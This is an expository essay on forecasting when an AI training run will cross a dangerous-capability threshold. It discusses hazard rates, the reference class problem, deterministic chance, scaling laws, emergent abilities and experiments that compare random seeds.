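Letting the runs continue until they cross would be quicker. Suppose the original run crosses at 13.7, and a run with a new seed crosses within half a checkpoint of that. Bob expected this, but Alice would have given it a probability of about 2.7%, so this one match multiplies the odds in Bob's favour by about 37.

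Alice could explain the clean repeats by saying that she was wrong about the rate. Suppose she initially thought the hazard was equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.2 per checkpoint. She would have given the first run a 48% chance of staying clean through checkpoint 10. If it did, she would think the lower rate more likely and give a second run a 72% chance. The first run's result now affects her forecast for the second, even though she still believes that chance acts separately in each run. This explanation doesn't work for a cluster of crossings, because a constant hazard scatters the crossing points widely whatever its rate.

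Alice and Bob are extreme cases. If the score drifts with some noise, the truth would lie somewhere between them. Runs with new seeds would then cross the threshold at similar but not identical points, and the question would be how much those points vary. For dangerous capabilities in the largest models, any estimate of this variation would have to be extrapolated from smaller models.

Another experiment, which would need less compute, would start several runs from the same checkpoint, such as checkpoint 10, and give each a different data order. If these runs crossed the threshold at very different points, the differences would have to come from chance in the later part of training. If they all crossed at about the same point, while complete runs with new seeds did not, the early part of training must have determined when they crossed. This experiment also avoids the difficulty with frailty,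 because it yields several crossing points from a single half-trained model.

### Which runs count as repetitions

The chance that a run crosses by a given checkpoint depends on what we hold fixed and what we let vary when we imagine repeating it. Suppose that this recipe with this seed would cross at 13.7, and that 5% of all seeds for the recipe would cross by checkpoint 10, as have 20% of the developer's recent runs and 40% of all comparable runs in the industry. The chance that this run crosses by checkpoint 10 is then 0% if we fix the recipe and the seed, 5% if we vary only the seed, 20% if we treat it as one of the developer's recent runs, and 40% if we treat it as one of the industry's comparable runs.

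Philosophers call this the reference class problem. People who think probabilities are frequencies face it because they have to say which cases to count. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other interpretations of probability have their own versions of it, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. So a developer who says the 5% is only an opinion still has to decide which facts about the run to base that opinion on.

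The usual advice would be to choose the narrowest reference class that has enough data. For the largest models, the only run with a given recipe is usually the one still in progress. The developer has to widen the class to include smaller models or older recipes, which adds runs that differ in ways that may matter. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. With thousands of small runs, such tools could help with predictions about small runs, but a frontier run is much closer to the individual case.

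### Whether a settled outcome can have a chance

If the seed settles the crossing point, a run's real chance of crossing may have to be either 0 or 1. Schaffer holds this view about deterministic worlds in general in *Deterministic Chance?*. Glynn (2010) sets out one of Schaffer's arguments in *Deterministic Chance* in order to reject it. The argument starts from David Lewis's principle that a reasonable person who knew the laws of nature and all of history so far would be exactly as confident in an event as its chance warrants. In a deterministic world, the laws and the history together imply whether the event will happen. This person would therefore be certain one way or the other, so the chance must be 1 or 0.

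Glynn replies that chances depend on the level at which one describes the world. If two pea plants each carry both versions of the gene for pea shape and both versions of the gene for pea colour, Mendel's laws of inheritance give a chance of 0.25 that their offspring will have two matching copies of each gene. Those laws could hold, and biologists could rely on them, even if the particles in the plants followed deterministic laws. The chance would then be 0.25 at the level of genes and 0 or 1 at the level of particles. Glynn thinks that both are genuine chances and that they don't conflict.

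According to a related argument, an event can have a chance between 0 and 1 only if it could go either way given the same past and the same laws. Emery, in *Compatibilism about Chance and Determinism*, replies that this argument rests either on an unpopular view of time or on reasoning that would remove chance from science altogether. Lyon, in *Deterministic probability*, disagrees with both sides and argues that the probabilities in theories like statistical mechanics are a third kind of thing, distinct from chances and degrees of belief.

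A seeded training run is an unusually clear case for this dispute because the hidden cause, the seed, is a number in a file. If Schaffer is right, then (leaving the hardware aside) "this run has a 30% chance of crossing by checkpoint 12" can only be a statement of someone's confidence. On Glynn's view, it could be a fact about the run described at the level of its recipe. But that view depends on laws at that level, and nobody has laws for training recipes that are as well tested as Mendel's.

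A developer can plan how often to test without settling this dispute. It is enough to know that 30% of seeds would cross the threshold by checkpoint 12. Repeated runs would measure that proportion, and everyone in the dispute can accept it.

### Rates for faults that are not random

Safety engineers have faced the same question about machines. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, separates random hardware failures from systematic failures. Random hardware failures happen at unpredictable times as parts degrade, and the standard sets numerical targets for how often they may cause trouble. Systematic failures follow deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake, and the standard deals with them mainly by requiring careful development methods. Installing a second copy of a component protects against random failures but not against a design mistake,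 because both copies share it.

Like a systematic failure, a dangerous capability is present in every copy of the finished weights. If the threshold framing is right, nearly every run of the same recipe that trains for long enough also produces it.

Rates can still be useful for systematic faults. Software reliability theory has used them for decades, although a bug has the same effect every time the program receives the same input. For example, a program that crashes whenever a customer's date of birth is 29 February will crash for about one customer in 1,461. At 100 customers an hour, that is about one crash every 15 hours. The crashes occur at irregular times, and a constant hazard describes them well. The randomness comes from the customers, so the rate could change if the company switched to a different group of customers, even if the program stayed the same.

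So a rate can describe real variation in a deterministic system, as long as the system's inputs vary. In training, the seed and the sampled attempts could supply that variation, as the customers do, if they move the crossing point enough. If they hardly move it, the hazard a developer writes down before the run mostly reflects what the developer doesn't know.

### Step hazard

Some recent economic models of AI development contain a rate that can be read as describing either chance or ignorance. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) splits the danger that humans irreversibly lose control over AI into two parts, following a distinction Nick Bostrom made in 2014. State hazard comes from AI models that already exist and builds up with every month they stay in use. Step hazard comes from moving on to a more capable model, "whose properties nobody yet knows", and builds up with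 every unit of capability gained.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, writes the hazard per month as

[h(F) + k(F) × F′] × exp(−S).

Here F is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and F′ is its gain per month. The state hazard is h(F), the step hazard per unit of capability is k(F), and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. If a company doubles F′, it reaches a given capability in half as many months, so for a given S the total step hazard is unchanged. During a pause, F′ and the step hazard are both zero.

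In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Half of that is step hazard, which by itself would give a 50% chance. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes the equal split, so these figures are not measurements. The catastrophe is a loss of control rather than a model's acquisition of a cyber or biological skill, so the form of the rate matters here, but the numbers can't be carried over to crossing points.

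k(F) could mean that each gain in capability is a fresh gamble. It could also represent our uncertainty about where an already fixed level of capability lies, above which models become uncontrollable. The formula fits the second reading better. If a company trains another model with the same capability as its last one, F doesn't change, so the company adds no step hazard. If the danger came from luck in each training run, the new run should add some.

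The readings also have different implications when there are several companies. Gan's baseline, which suits a danger that is the same unknown fact for everyone, divides the hazard by the number of companies. Adding a company therefore doesn't raise the industry's total hazard if all companies put the same share of their compute into research. A variant gives each company its own fixed hazard, which suits a danger that arises by chance at each company separately. In the cases Gan calculates with this variant, the overall risk rises with the number of companies.

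Testing would work differently too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next model is past the dangerous level, and that this uncertainty is entirely due to ignorance. A perfect test would change the figure to 100% one time in ten and to 0% otherwise, so the average would still be 10%. Gan counts testing as part of the safety research that lowers the hazard, which is reasonable if companies act on bad results. A company that ran the test and carried on regardless would learn more about the danger without reducing it.

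## How predictably capability rises with compute

In the running example, an observer who sees the ten scores and expects a crossing at checkpoint 15 assumes that the scores will keep rising as they have so far. The best reason to think real models behave this way comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute. They work well for a model's skill at predicting text. Their record on other skills is mixed, and most of those tests have used harmless skills, such as school science and simple programming.

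### Scaling laws for loss

A model's loss on a fragment of text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that fragment coming next. Developers average this over a large sample of text, and a lower average means better predictions. An average loss of 2.1 means the model typically gave the right fragment a probability of about 12%.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used scaling law for loss. In slightly different notation, it is

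loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. E is a floor that stays however large N and D become, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β by training many small models. Compute is proportional to N × D, since the whole network processes every fragment of text.

Suppose the floor is 1.7, the exponents α and β are both 0.3, and a developer's best model has a loss of 2.1. With ten times the compute, the developer gets the lowest loss by multiplying both N and D by the square root of ten, about 3.2. Each fraction in the formula then shrinks by a factor of 3.2^0.3, or about 1.41. The part of the loss above the floor falls from 0.40 to 0.28, so the new loss is 1.98. Another tenfold increase in compute would lower it to 1.90.

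Forecasts of this kind have done well for moderate increases in compute. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) repeated a test in which formulas fitted to 400 runs were used to predict seven larger runs, with 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute. Its own formula did as well as one that other researchers had designed for the same data, and substantially better than the formula above. The results therefore follow a regular pattern, but the choice of formula affects how well larger runs can be predicted.

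Researchers can also miss this regularity if they try too few combinations of settings. Lourie and colleagues fitted their law to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on a model with 268 million. They couldn't find a law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations at each size. It emerged with 64 combinations and became accurate with 256. The share of combinations that came close to the best possible loss rose with model size, from 7.9% at 4 million weights to 28.1% at 134 million. This suggests that frontier runs may depend less on the exact settings than small experiments do, although frontier models are far larger than 134 million weights.

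Lourie and colleagues warn against extending a law too far, even with good settings. They made several independent estimates, each from a sample of 128 runs of small models. The estimates agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, because small models give little information about the floor, E.

Another difficulty in applying these laws to a single run is that they compare finished models. Developers usually make the adjustments to the weights smaller and smaller towards the end of a run. In the experiments by Lourie and colleagues, adding this final phase cut the law's error on the largest model by 98%. A checkpoint from the middle of a run hasn't been through this phase, so the laws will presumably describe it less well.

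### What a forecast of loss leaves open

A developer who knows that the next model will have a loss of 1.98 still has to work out what a model with that loss can do. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same training data and loss have much the same capabilities, even if they differ in size or architecture, but they note that these capabilities are often hard to predict.

If that holds for dangerous capabilities, Bob is more or less right in his argument with Alice, and forecasting is hard even though luck matters little. But Lourie and colleagues could check the correspondence only on tasks that very small models can partly do, and they expect it to fail if the data change.

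### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph, the score stays at zero, or at the level of guessing, as models grow, and then rises sharply.

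In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that many of these jumps come from how researchers measure performance. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that they gave two reasons. Some metrics are all-or-nothing, so a nearly correct answer scores no higher than a completely wrong one, and some test sets are too small to detect a low success rate.

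Consider a task with 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of completing the task is the chance of succeeding at one step, raised to the power of 20.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 75% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |

The left column rises evenly, while the right column seems to jump suddenly. In 100 attempts at the whole task, the model would most likely have no successes in the first row and about 36 in the last.

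Hu and colleagues object that a smoother metric doesn't explain away a sudden rise in the metric people care about. An attacker needs all 20 steps to work, so the jump from 1% to 36% is real and matters. But recording success at each step gives testers more warning, because they can use it to calculate when the whole task will become feasible. Records of completed tasks alone give them almost no basis for predicting this.

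The choice of metric doesn't move the crossing point, though. If the line is a 30% chance of completing the task, the model reaches it when its chance at each step reaches about 94%, and these are one and the same moment. So if two runs cross at different points, they do so on either metric. Schaeffer and his coauthors offer a reason to expect more warning than the early graphs suggested, but their argument has no bearing on how much crossing points vary between seeds. (Some apparent jumps may even come from that variation, if runs of the same recipe fall into two groups, one with the skill and one without.)

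The steps of a real task also vary in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of succeeding at each of 19 steps and a 5% chance at the last. Putting its average, 94.3%, into the formula gives about a 31% chance of completing the task, but the true figure is about 4%. A model that can notice a mistake and try again will do better than the formula implies. To forecast a model's success at a cyberattack this way, a tester would have to know which steps are hard and whether a failed step ends the attempt.

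### Measuring very small success rates

Hu and colleagues addressed the second reason. They kept the metric and measured success rates far below what an ordinary test can detect. In their method, PassUntil, the model keeps answering a question until it gets one or two correct answers or reaches a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If the first correct answer comes on attempt 40,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 40,000.

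They also derived a formula for how such rates should grow. The chance of producing a whole correct answer is the product of the chances of producing each of its fragments. Minus the logarithm of that product is the sum of the losses on the fragments. If each of those losses shrinks towards zero at the same rate as models grow, the result is

success rate = exp(−c/N^α),

where c and α are constants for the task.

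Suppose a small model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. Minus the natural logarithm of its success rate is then about 11.5, and suppose each doubling of the model's size reduces that number by a fifth. After four doublings the success rate is 0.9%, which a test with 100 questions could easily miss. After ten it is 29%. On an ordinary graph, the success rate looks close to zero for the first four doublings, but someone who can measure such small rates can already estimate how fast the logarithm is shrinking and forecast the later success rates.

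Hu and colleagues tried this with models of 0.03 to 1.5 billion weights, and used them to predict the performance of a model with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, a programming test, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and the model achieved 5.990%. That accuracy was probably partly luck, since their three other predictions by the same method were off by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19% of the true rates. They also extrapolated only a short way, to about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model used for the fit.

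Some skills improved faster than the formula predicts. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, improvement sped up as the models grew. On the other three, some data were missing because the smallest models never succeeded. A forecaster who used the formula on a skill like this would predict the crossing too late, which is more dangerous than predicting it too early.

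Long chains of steps can't explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if every step follows the formula, the success rate for the whole chain either follows it or falls behind it, because the hardest step increasingly limits the model. They suggest that a large model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one eventually takes over. This fits their curves, but they say they have only tested it superficially. If they are right, early measurements could describe a mechanism that later stops mattering.

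PassUntil would suit some dangerous capabilities better than others. It needs an automatic check of each answer and a task at which guessing never works, so it might suit an exercise where the model must retrieve a secret file from a protected computer. It wouldn't suit a multiple-choice test about pathogens, where guessing among four options gets 25% of the answers right. It can also be slow. If each break-in attempt takes an hour, 100,000 attempts take more than eleven years of running time, although many copies of the model could work at once.

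### Recent tests of forecasting

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how performance changed as loss fell. Performance improved smoothly and predictably in 18 of them (39%). In the rest, it got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or rose abruptly.

They then compared ten of the tasks with results from a second study, and three followed different trends. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in the first study but improved smoothly in the second. One difference between the studies was the number of answer choices. Another task showed no trend in the second study, apparently because the models in that study were too similar. The 39% therefore describes one set of experiments, not the share of all skills that are predictable.

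The most encouraging recent result comes from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025). In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they predicted accuracy directly from compute, without first predicting loss, using a formula with the same shape as Hu's. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion weights and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They used the smaller runs to predict the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on school mathematics problems. In their comparison, predicting loss first and then accuracy gave errors about three times as large, which they attribute to mistakes in the first step carrying over into the second.

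These two results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues used a curve that can start slowly and then climb steeply, so it can fit some of the abrupt improvements that Lourie, Hu and Cho counted as irregular. They also kept to one training recipe, except in a separate set of runs on general web text without the added code and mathematics. In those runs, performance on code and mathematics stayed at chance, so the relation between compute and a skill evidently depends on the recipe.

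Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because the results were too noisy. They found that forecasts became reliable only above a minimum amount of compute, which varied by task. This is a serious limitation for forecasting dangerous capabilities, since a warning would be most valuable while the model still has almost none of the skill.

An error in the predicted score also causes an error in the predicted crossing point, and the size of that error depends on how fast the score rises. In the running example, scores rise by 4 points per checkpoint, so an error of 2 points moves the crossing by half a checkpoint. If a score gains only 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the same error changes the compute needed to reach the crossing by a factor of about 1.6. A forecast can therefore predict scores closely and still leave a wide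 range of possible crossing points.

A few forecasts have spanned larger gaps in compute. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval from models with a thousandth of the compute, according to Krajewski and colleagues, although larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems. Hu and colleagues add that OpenAI didn't disclose its method and acknowledged that it still couldn't predict some abilities. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that its formula, which also accounts for how much relevant text the model receives with a question, worked for models spanning a thousandfold range of compute. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes attempts to predict emergent abilities from simpler tasks that small models can already do. The emergent abilities were harder to predict than others, but predicting them wasn't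 hopeless.

All of these forecasts extrapolate from one set of models to another, but a developer at checkpoint 10 needs to extrapolate within a run. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested this by fitting curves to early checkpoints and extending them to about four times the compute in pre-training and nearly twice the compute in post-training. In post-training, the average error was 3.8% of the range the measure covered during the run.

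That is close to the developer's situation, with ten checkpoints done and ten to go, and it is probably the best direct evidence for the threshold framing. But the curves tracked substitute measures, which the researchers chose partly because those measures followed a simple path. The substitutes put the post-training checkpoints in nearly the same order as accuracy did (the rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), but a developer can't predict when a score will reach 60 from the order alone.

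### The trend across the field

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Data from 1 September 2026 show that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since then, compared with a trend of 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model.

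Extending the newer trend to mid-November 2026 gives a best score of about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. That month, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. This is at the top of the interval, and they describe it as above the trend. The comparison is a little uncertain because Epoch AI has changed the statistical model behind the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so older and newer scores may not match exactly.

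A trend that forecasts the best score to within a few points is useful to governments and companies, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens inside one training run. The index plots finished models by release date, and developers choose when to release models and change their training recipes between them. The trend for reasoning models also rests on only 13 models, each of which set a record when it came out, so a run that went unexpectedly badly would not appear in it.

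Averaging also hides randomness. Suppose an index counts how many of 100 skills a model has, and every training run acquires each skill independently at a constant hazard. When a typical run has half of the skills, the standard deviation of the count across runs is only 5. The index would rise smoothly and be easy to forecast, even though nobody could predict which skill would come next. Real skills aren't independent, but the example shows that an index can rise smoothly even when there is a lot of randomness in its parts.

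A model's scores on individual skills can differ from its overall score. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra an overall score of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. A sharp change in a single skill, like the 2026 jump in cyber capability, can be hard to see in the overall score.

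The trend has also sped up. Extending the 6-point trend to August 2025 would have given an expected best score of about 138, but GPT-5 came out that month and scored 150. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

Each run contains a similar change, when pre-training ends and reinforcement learning begins. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI's published figures show little difference in pre-training loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 126 and GPT-5.2 scored 153. The loss figures are somewhat uncertain because OpenAI measured them on a small sample of text and changed how it divides text into fragments. Unless they are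 badly wrong, most of the 27-point gain came from what OpenAI did after pre-training, and a scaling law for pre-training loss would not have predicted it.

### What a dangerous capability would have to be like

To forecast when a model will cross a capability threshold, a developer needs a score that starts to rise well before the model reaches it. Cyber skills are promising because a program can check whether each stage of an attack worked. Biological skills are harder to score this way, because a trial with human volunteers might produce only a handful of successes for each model, and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons has no scale.

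The score must also keep the same relation to compute all the way to the line. Most of the tests above extended a curve to between two and seven times the compute, using the same training recipe and measuring ordinary skills. A developer halfway through pre-training who wants to predict the model's abilities at the end of it needs no more than that, at least if dangerous skills behave like ordinary ones. Predicting at that stage what the model will be able to do after reinforcement learning is much harder, and developers have very little evidence to rely on.

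Finally, the developer has to know the score at which the model becomes dangerous. If that threshold might be anywhere between 50 and 70, the crossing in the running example could come anywhere from checkpoint 12.5 to checkpoint 17.5, even if the scores rise in a straight line. Noise in the scores produced a narrower range, 1.1 checkpoints either side of checkpoint 10. Repeating the run with new seeds wouldn't narrow the range that comes from the threshold, because the threshold would be just as uncertain in every run. The developer would have to find out how much real harm a model with a given score makes possible.

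## Differences between runs of the same pre-training recipe

Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so a forecast based on smaller models can get the trend right without showing how much luck affected any one run. Some studies of fairly small models have repeated the same recipe with many random seeds. Their results help show whether every model learns a given skill by the end of its run, and whether the models that learn it do so at about the same point.

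### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to add and to count. They used 200 seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for counting. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The 40-digit test should show whether a model has learned a general method of adding or one that works only at the lengths used in training.

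At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters. One cluster did well on the longer sums and the other did badly, although every run had the same data and settings.

This gives a third explanation of why abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, besides all-or-nothing metrics and real jumps in ability. Suppose 40% of seeds succeed at one size and 60% at the next. The chance of success has risen only moderately, but the most common result has switched from failure to success, and a researcher with one model per size will often see a leap. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in the addition task. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. In the counting task, they could pick one seed whose scores leapt as the models grew and another whose scores rose in nearly a straight line. (The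 same seed number has no meaningful connection between models of different sizes, so each of these curves is really a series of separate draws.)

Networks still needed a minimum size. Single-layer networks, however wide, never solved the longer counting problems, although they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. In the addition task, highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads (a component explained below) per layer. Most seeds succeeded only at sizes well above these minimums. At sizes in between, a developer who trained one model and saw it fail could wrongly conclude that the recipe could not produce the skill.

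The chance of success doesn't always rise with model size either. In the counting task, widening the network made success less likely over part of the range, so average accuracy fell and then recovered. Among successful runs, accuracy kept rising as the network widened.

An all-or-nothing metric could split runs that differ only slightly into two clusters. Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored each sum by the model's highest loss on any fragment of it, which changes smoothly as the weights change. The runs still formed clusters by this measure.

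They then tested real language models. Training 80 from scratch would have been too expensive, so they took a finished model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model further on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most models scored close to 0%. At 10%, the models split into a cluster near 0% and a cluster at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better.

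Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that scores 0% isn't answering in the right format. The seeds therefore mostly determined whether a model relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question, which is very different from acquiring a dangerous skill. Also, only the top of the network was randomized, and everything below it came from the same original run. The experiment shows that chance can split real language models into clusters, but it can't show how much complete runs with new seeds would differ.

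Another of their experiments did train models from scratch, with 80 seeds for each setting. The models learned to turn statements into questions from training examples that fitted two different rules. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so "The dog that can't swim can run" becomes "Can the dog that can't swim run?" The other rule moves the first auxiliary, which produces "Can't the dog that swim can run?" Only the final test contained sentences for which the two rules gave different answers. With six-layer networks and data that mostly favoured the correct rule, most seeds scored 100% on the test and some scored 0%.

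The runs that scored 0% had learned a consistent rule that fitted all their practice questions, so there is no particular reason to think they were just slow. This matters for the threshold framing because a developer would see a low score whether the skill was delayed or the run had settled on a different solution.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on the other side. It extends Pythia, a family of openly available language models, to ten complete pre-training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seeds changed both the initial weights and how the text was shuffled and packed. Each run had 143,000 steps and saved 154 checkpoints.

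They concluded that language modelling is largely stable. Among models of the same size, average accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice tests followed much the same path in nearly every run. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers in final accuracy. Both were at the largest size, and they were also the only runs in which the loss suddenly spiked during training.

However, the seed had quite a large effect on which questions a model got right, even though it had little effect on how many. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between the answers of models trained with different seeds, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. From about step 10,000 onwards, agreement stayed at about 0.5. If two models choose evenly among four options, they agree on 25% of questions by chance, and a value of 0.5 means they agree on about 62%.

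This makes the two studies easier to reconcile, because an average over hundreds of questions hides the effect of luck, just as an index of many skills does. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in their Qwen experiment, where the ordinary training loss had a smooth distribution with one peak across the 80 models, while the loss on MMLU questions formed clusters. Ten seeds are also too few to rule out occasional failures. If a tenth of all seeds failed to learn some skill, there would be a 35% chance that ten runs included no failures.

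A dangerous-capability evaluation might resemble either case. A score averaged over many tasks of varying difficulty would probably be stable across seeds, but a test of whether the model can find one particular kind of software flaw could be much less stable.

Van der Wal and colleagues also described each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their average size and spread, and fitted a model that divides each run into five stages. At the four smaller sizes, the runs changed stage at nearly the same steps. If the reported spreads in these steps are standard deviations, the coefficient of variation was never above about 0.14. The 410-million-weight runs were much less regular, even without the two outliers. Their first change came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps, although the last came at step 114,000 with a spread of only 4,900. These stages describe the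 weights rather than any skill, so they are only indirect evidence about when capabilities appear.

The two outliers left the usual sequence of stages well before their test scores fell behind, which suggests a developer could learn to recognise an unusual run early. But when van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict final scores from partial runs, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or about 84% of training.

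### When the skill appears

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies when individual skills appear, using ten seeds of Pythia at the same five sizes. In the main task, the model saw the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. Other tasks included completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out from a sentence about two people which of them received something.

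At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten seeds learned to repeat the list, but some of the smaller models never did. The step at which the skill appeared varied by seed and was earlier on average in larger models. The sentence about two people was harder, and at around the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights), most seeds often still couldn't do it.

Baherwani and colleagues define the onset of a skill as the point when the correct next fragment of text becomes the model's most likely one. This definition can make a gradual change look sudden. If the correct fragment's probability rises from 18% to 20% to 22% while the most likely wrong fragment stays at 21%, the recorded result changes from failure to success at the last step, even though the probability rose evenly.

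They therefore plotted the probability itself, and it also stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. So the definition isn't the whole reason the onset looks sharp, but three details weaken the impression of suddenness:

- **Gaps between checkpoints.** After the first thousand steps, Pythia saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps. The jump could have been gradual within that gap, though the gap is less than 1% of the whole run.
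- **The scale of the graph.** An ordinary graph can't show growth from one in a million to one in a thousand, which is the kind of growth that PassUntil is meant to detect.
- **One prompt at a time.** Each onset refers to a single prompt. Other prompts for the same task had different onsets, even within one run, and only seven of the ten largest models appear to have solved every copying prompt. A test that averaged over many prompts would rise more slowly.

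The differences between seeds remain despite this, because every run had to meet the same definition. But the skills were elementary and the models had fewer than a billion weights. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for more advanced skills and larger models.

Their results also suggest how variation in when runs learn a skill could lead to variation in whether they learn it. Suppose a skill appears suddenly, at a point that varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4.5 checkpoints, and every run stops at checkpoint 20. If the average onset is at checkpoint 20, half the runs will have the skill when they stop, so the final scores will form two clusters. If the average onset is at 15.5 in a larger model, about 84% of runs will have the skill, and if it is at 11, about 98% will. The chance of success rises smoothly with model size, although each run gains the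 skill suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues argue that earlier and more reliable learning in larger models explains the success rates that Zhao and colleagues measured. It probably explains skills like copying better than it explains the two grammar rules, where the unsuccessful runs had learned something else.

To find out what changes at the onset, the researchers looked at the attention heads, the parts of the network that set how much information each fragment of text receives from each earlier fragment. To repeat a list of numbers, for instance, one head can connect each number to the number before it, while another connects the current position to the same place in the original list. The heads spread attention fairly evenly before the onset and concentrated it on the relevant fragments afterwards.

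Baherwani and colleagues then took the last checkpoint without the skill and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from the next checkpoint, leaving everything else unchanged. The older checkpoint then recovered most of the newer one's performance. Evidently, it could already use the information and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

In artificial tasks, adding attention heads made the right patterns easier to learn. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so more heads give more chances of finding it. If the search were blind, the skill would have a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of appearing at each training step until it appeared.

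### A million attempts at a hidden rule

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested the idea of blind search on a problem that seems suited to it. In one version, the network receives a string of 50 random bits and must determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even, without being told which positions matter. There are 19,600 ways to choose three positions from 50, and a guess that gets two of them right is no better than a coin toss, so a searcher can't tell when it is getting closer.

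Networks learned the rule anyway. In most designs, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then rose quickly, as if the networks had found the answer by chance.

If the networks had been searching at random, trying one set of positions per step, the hazard would have been constant. About 6.7% of runs would then have succeeded within a tenth of the median time, and about 0.69% within a hundredth of it.

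Barak and colleagues ran a million trials, and none succeeded near the start. The histogram of success times rises to a peak and then has a long tail of slow runs. So for this task, the hazard must have been practically zero at first and then risen, which contradicts the memoryless view that the hazard is constant.

In the next experiment, the researchers trained networks repeatedly from the same initial weights, but with different random examples each time. Networks that shared initial weights had similar learning times, and most of the variation came from changing the initial weights. This is like the experiment proposed earlier, in which a developer starts several runs from a shared checkpoint, except that here the checkpoint is step 0.

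The timing was therefore random in that nobody could tell from the recipe when a network would succeed, but the initial weights largely determined it. Alice, who believes in a constant hazard, and Bob, who believes the recipe alone fixes the crossing point, would both be wrong about this task. A better description is a random draw at the start followed by fairly steady progress. In reliability terms, the runs differ in frailty, and a long wait is partly a sign of an unlucky start.

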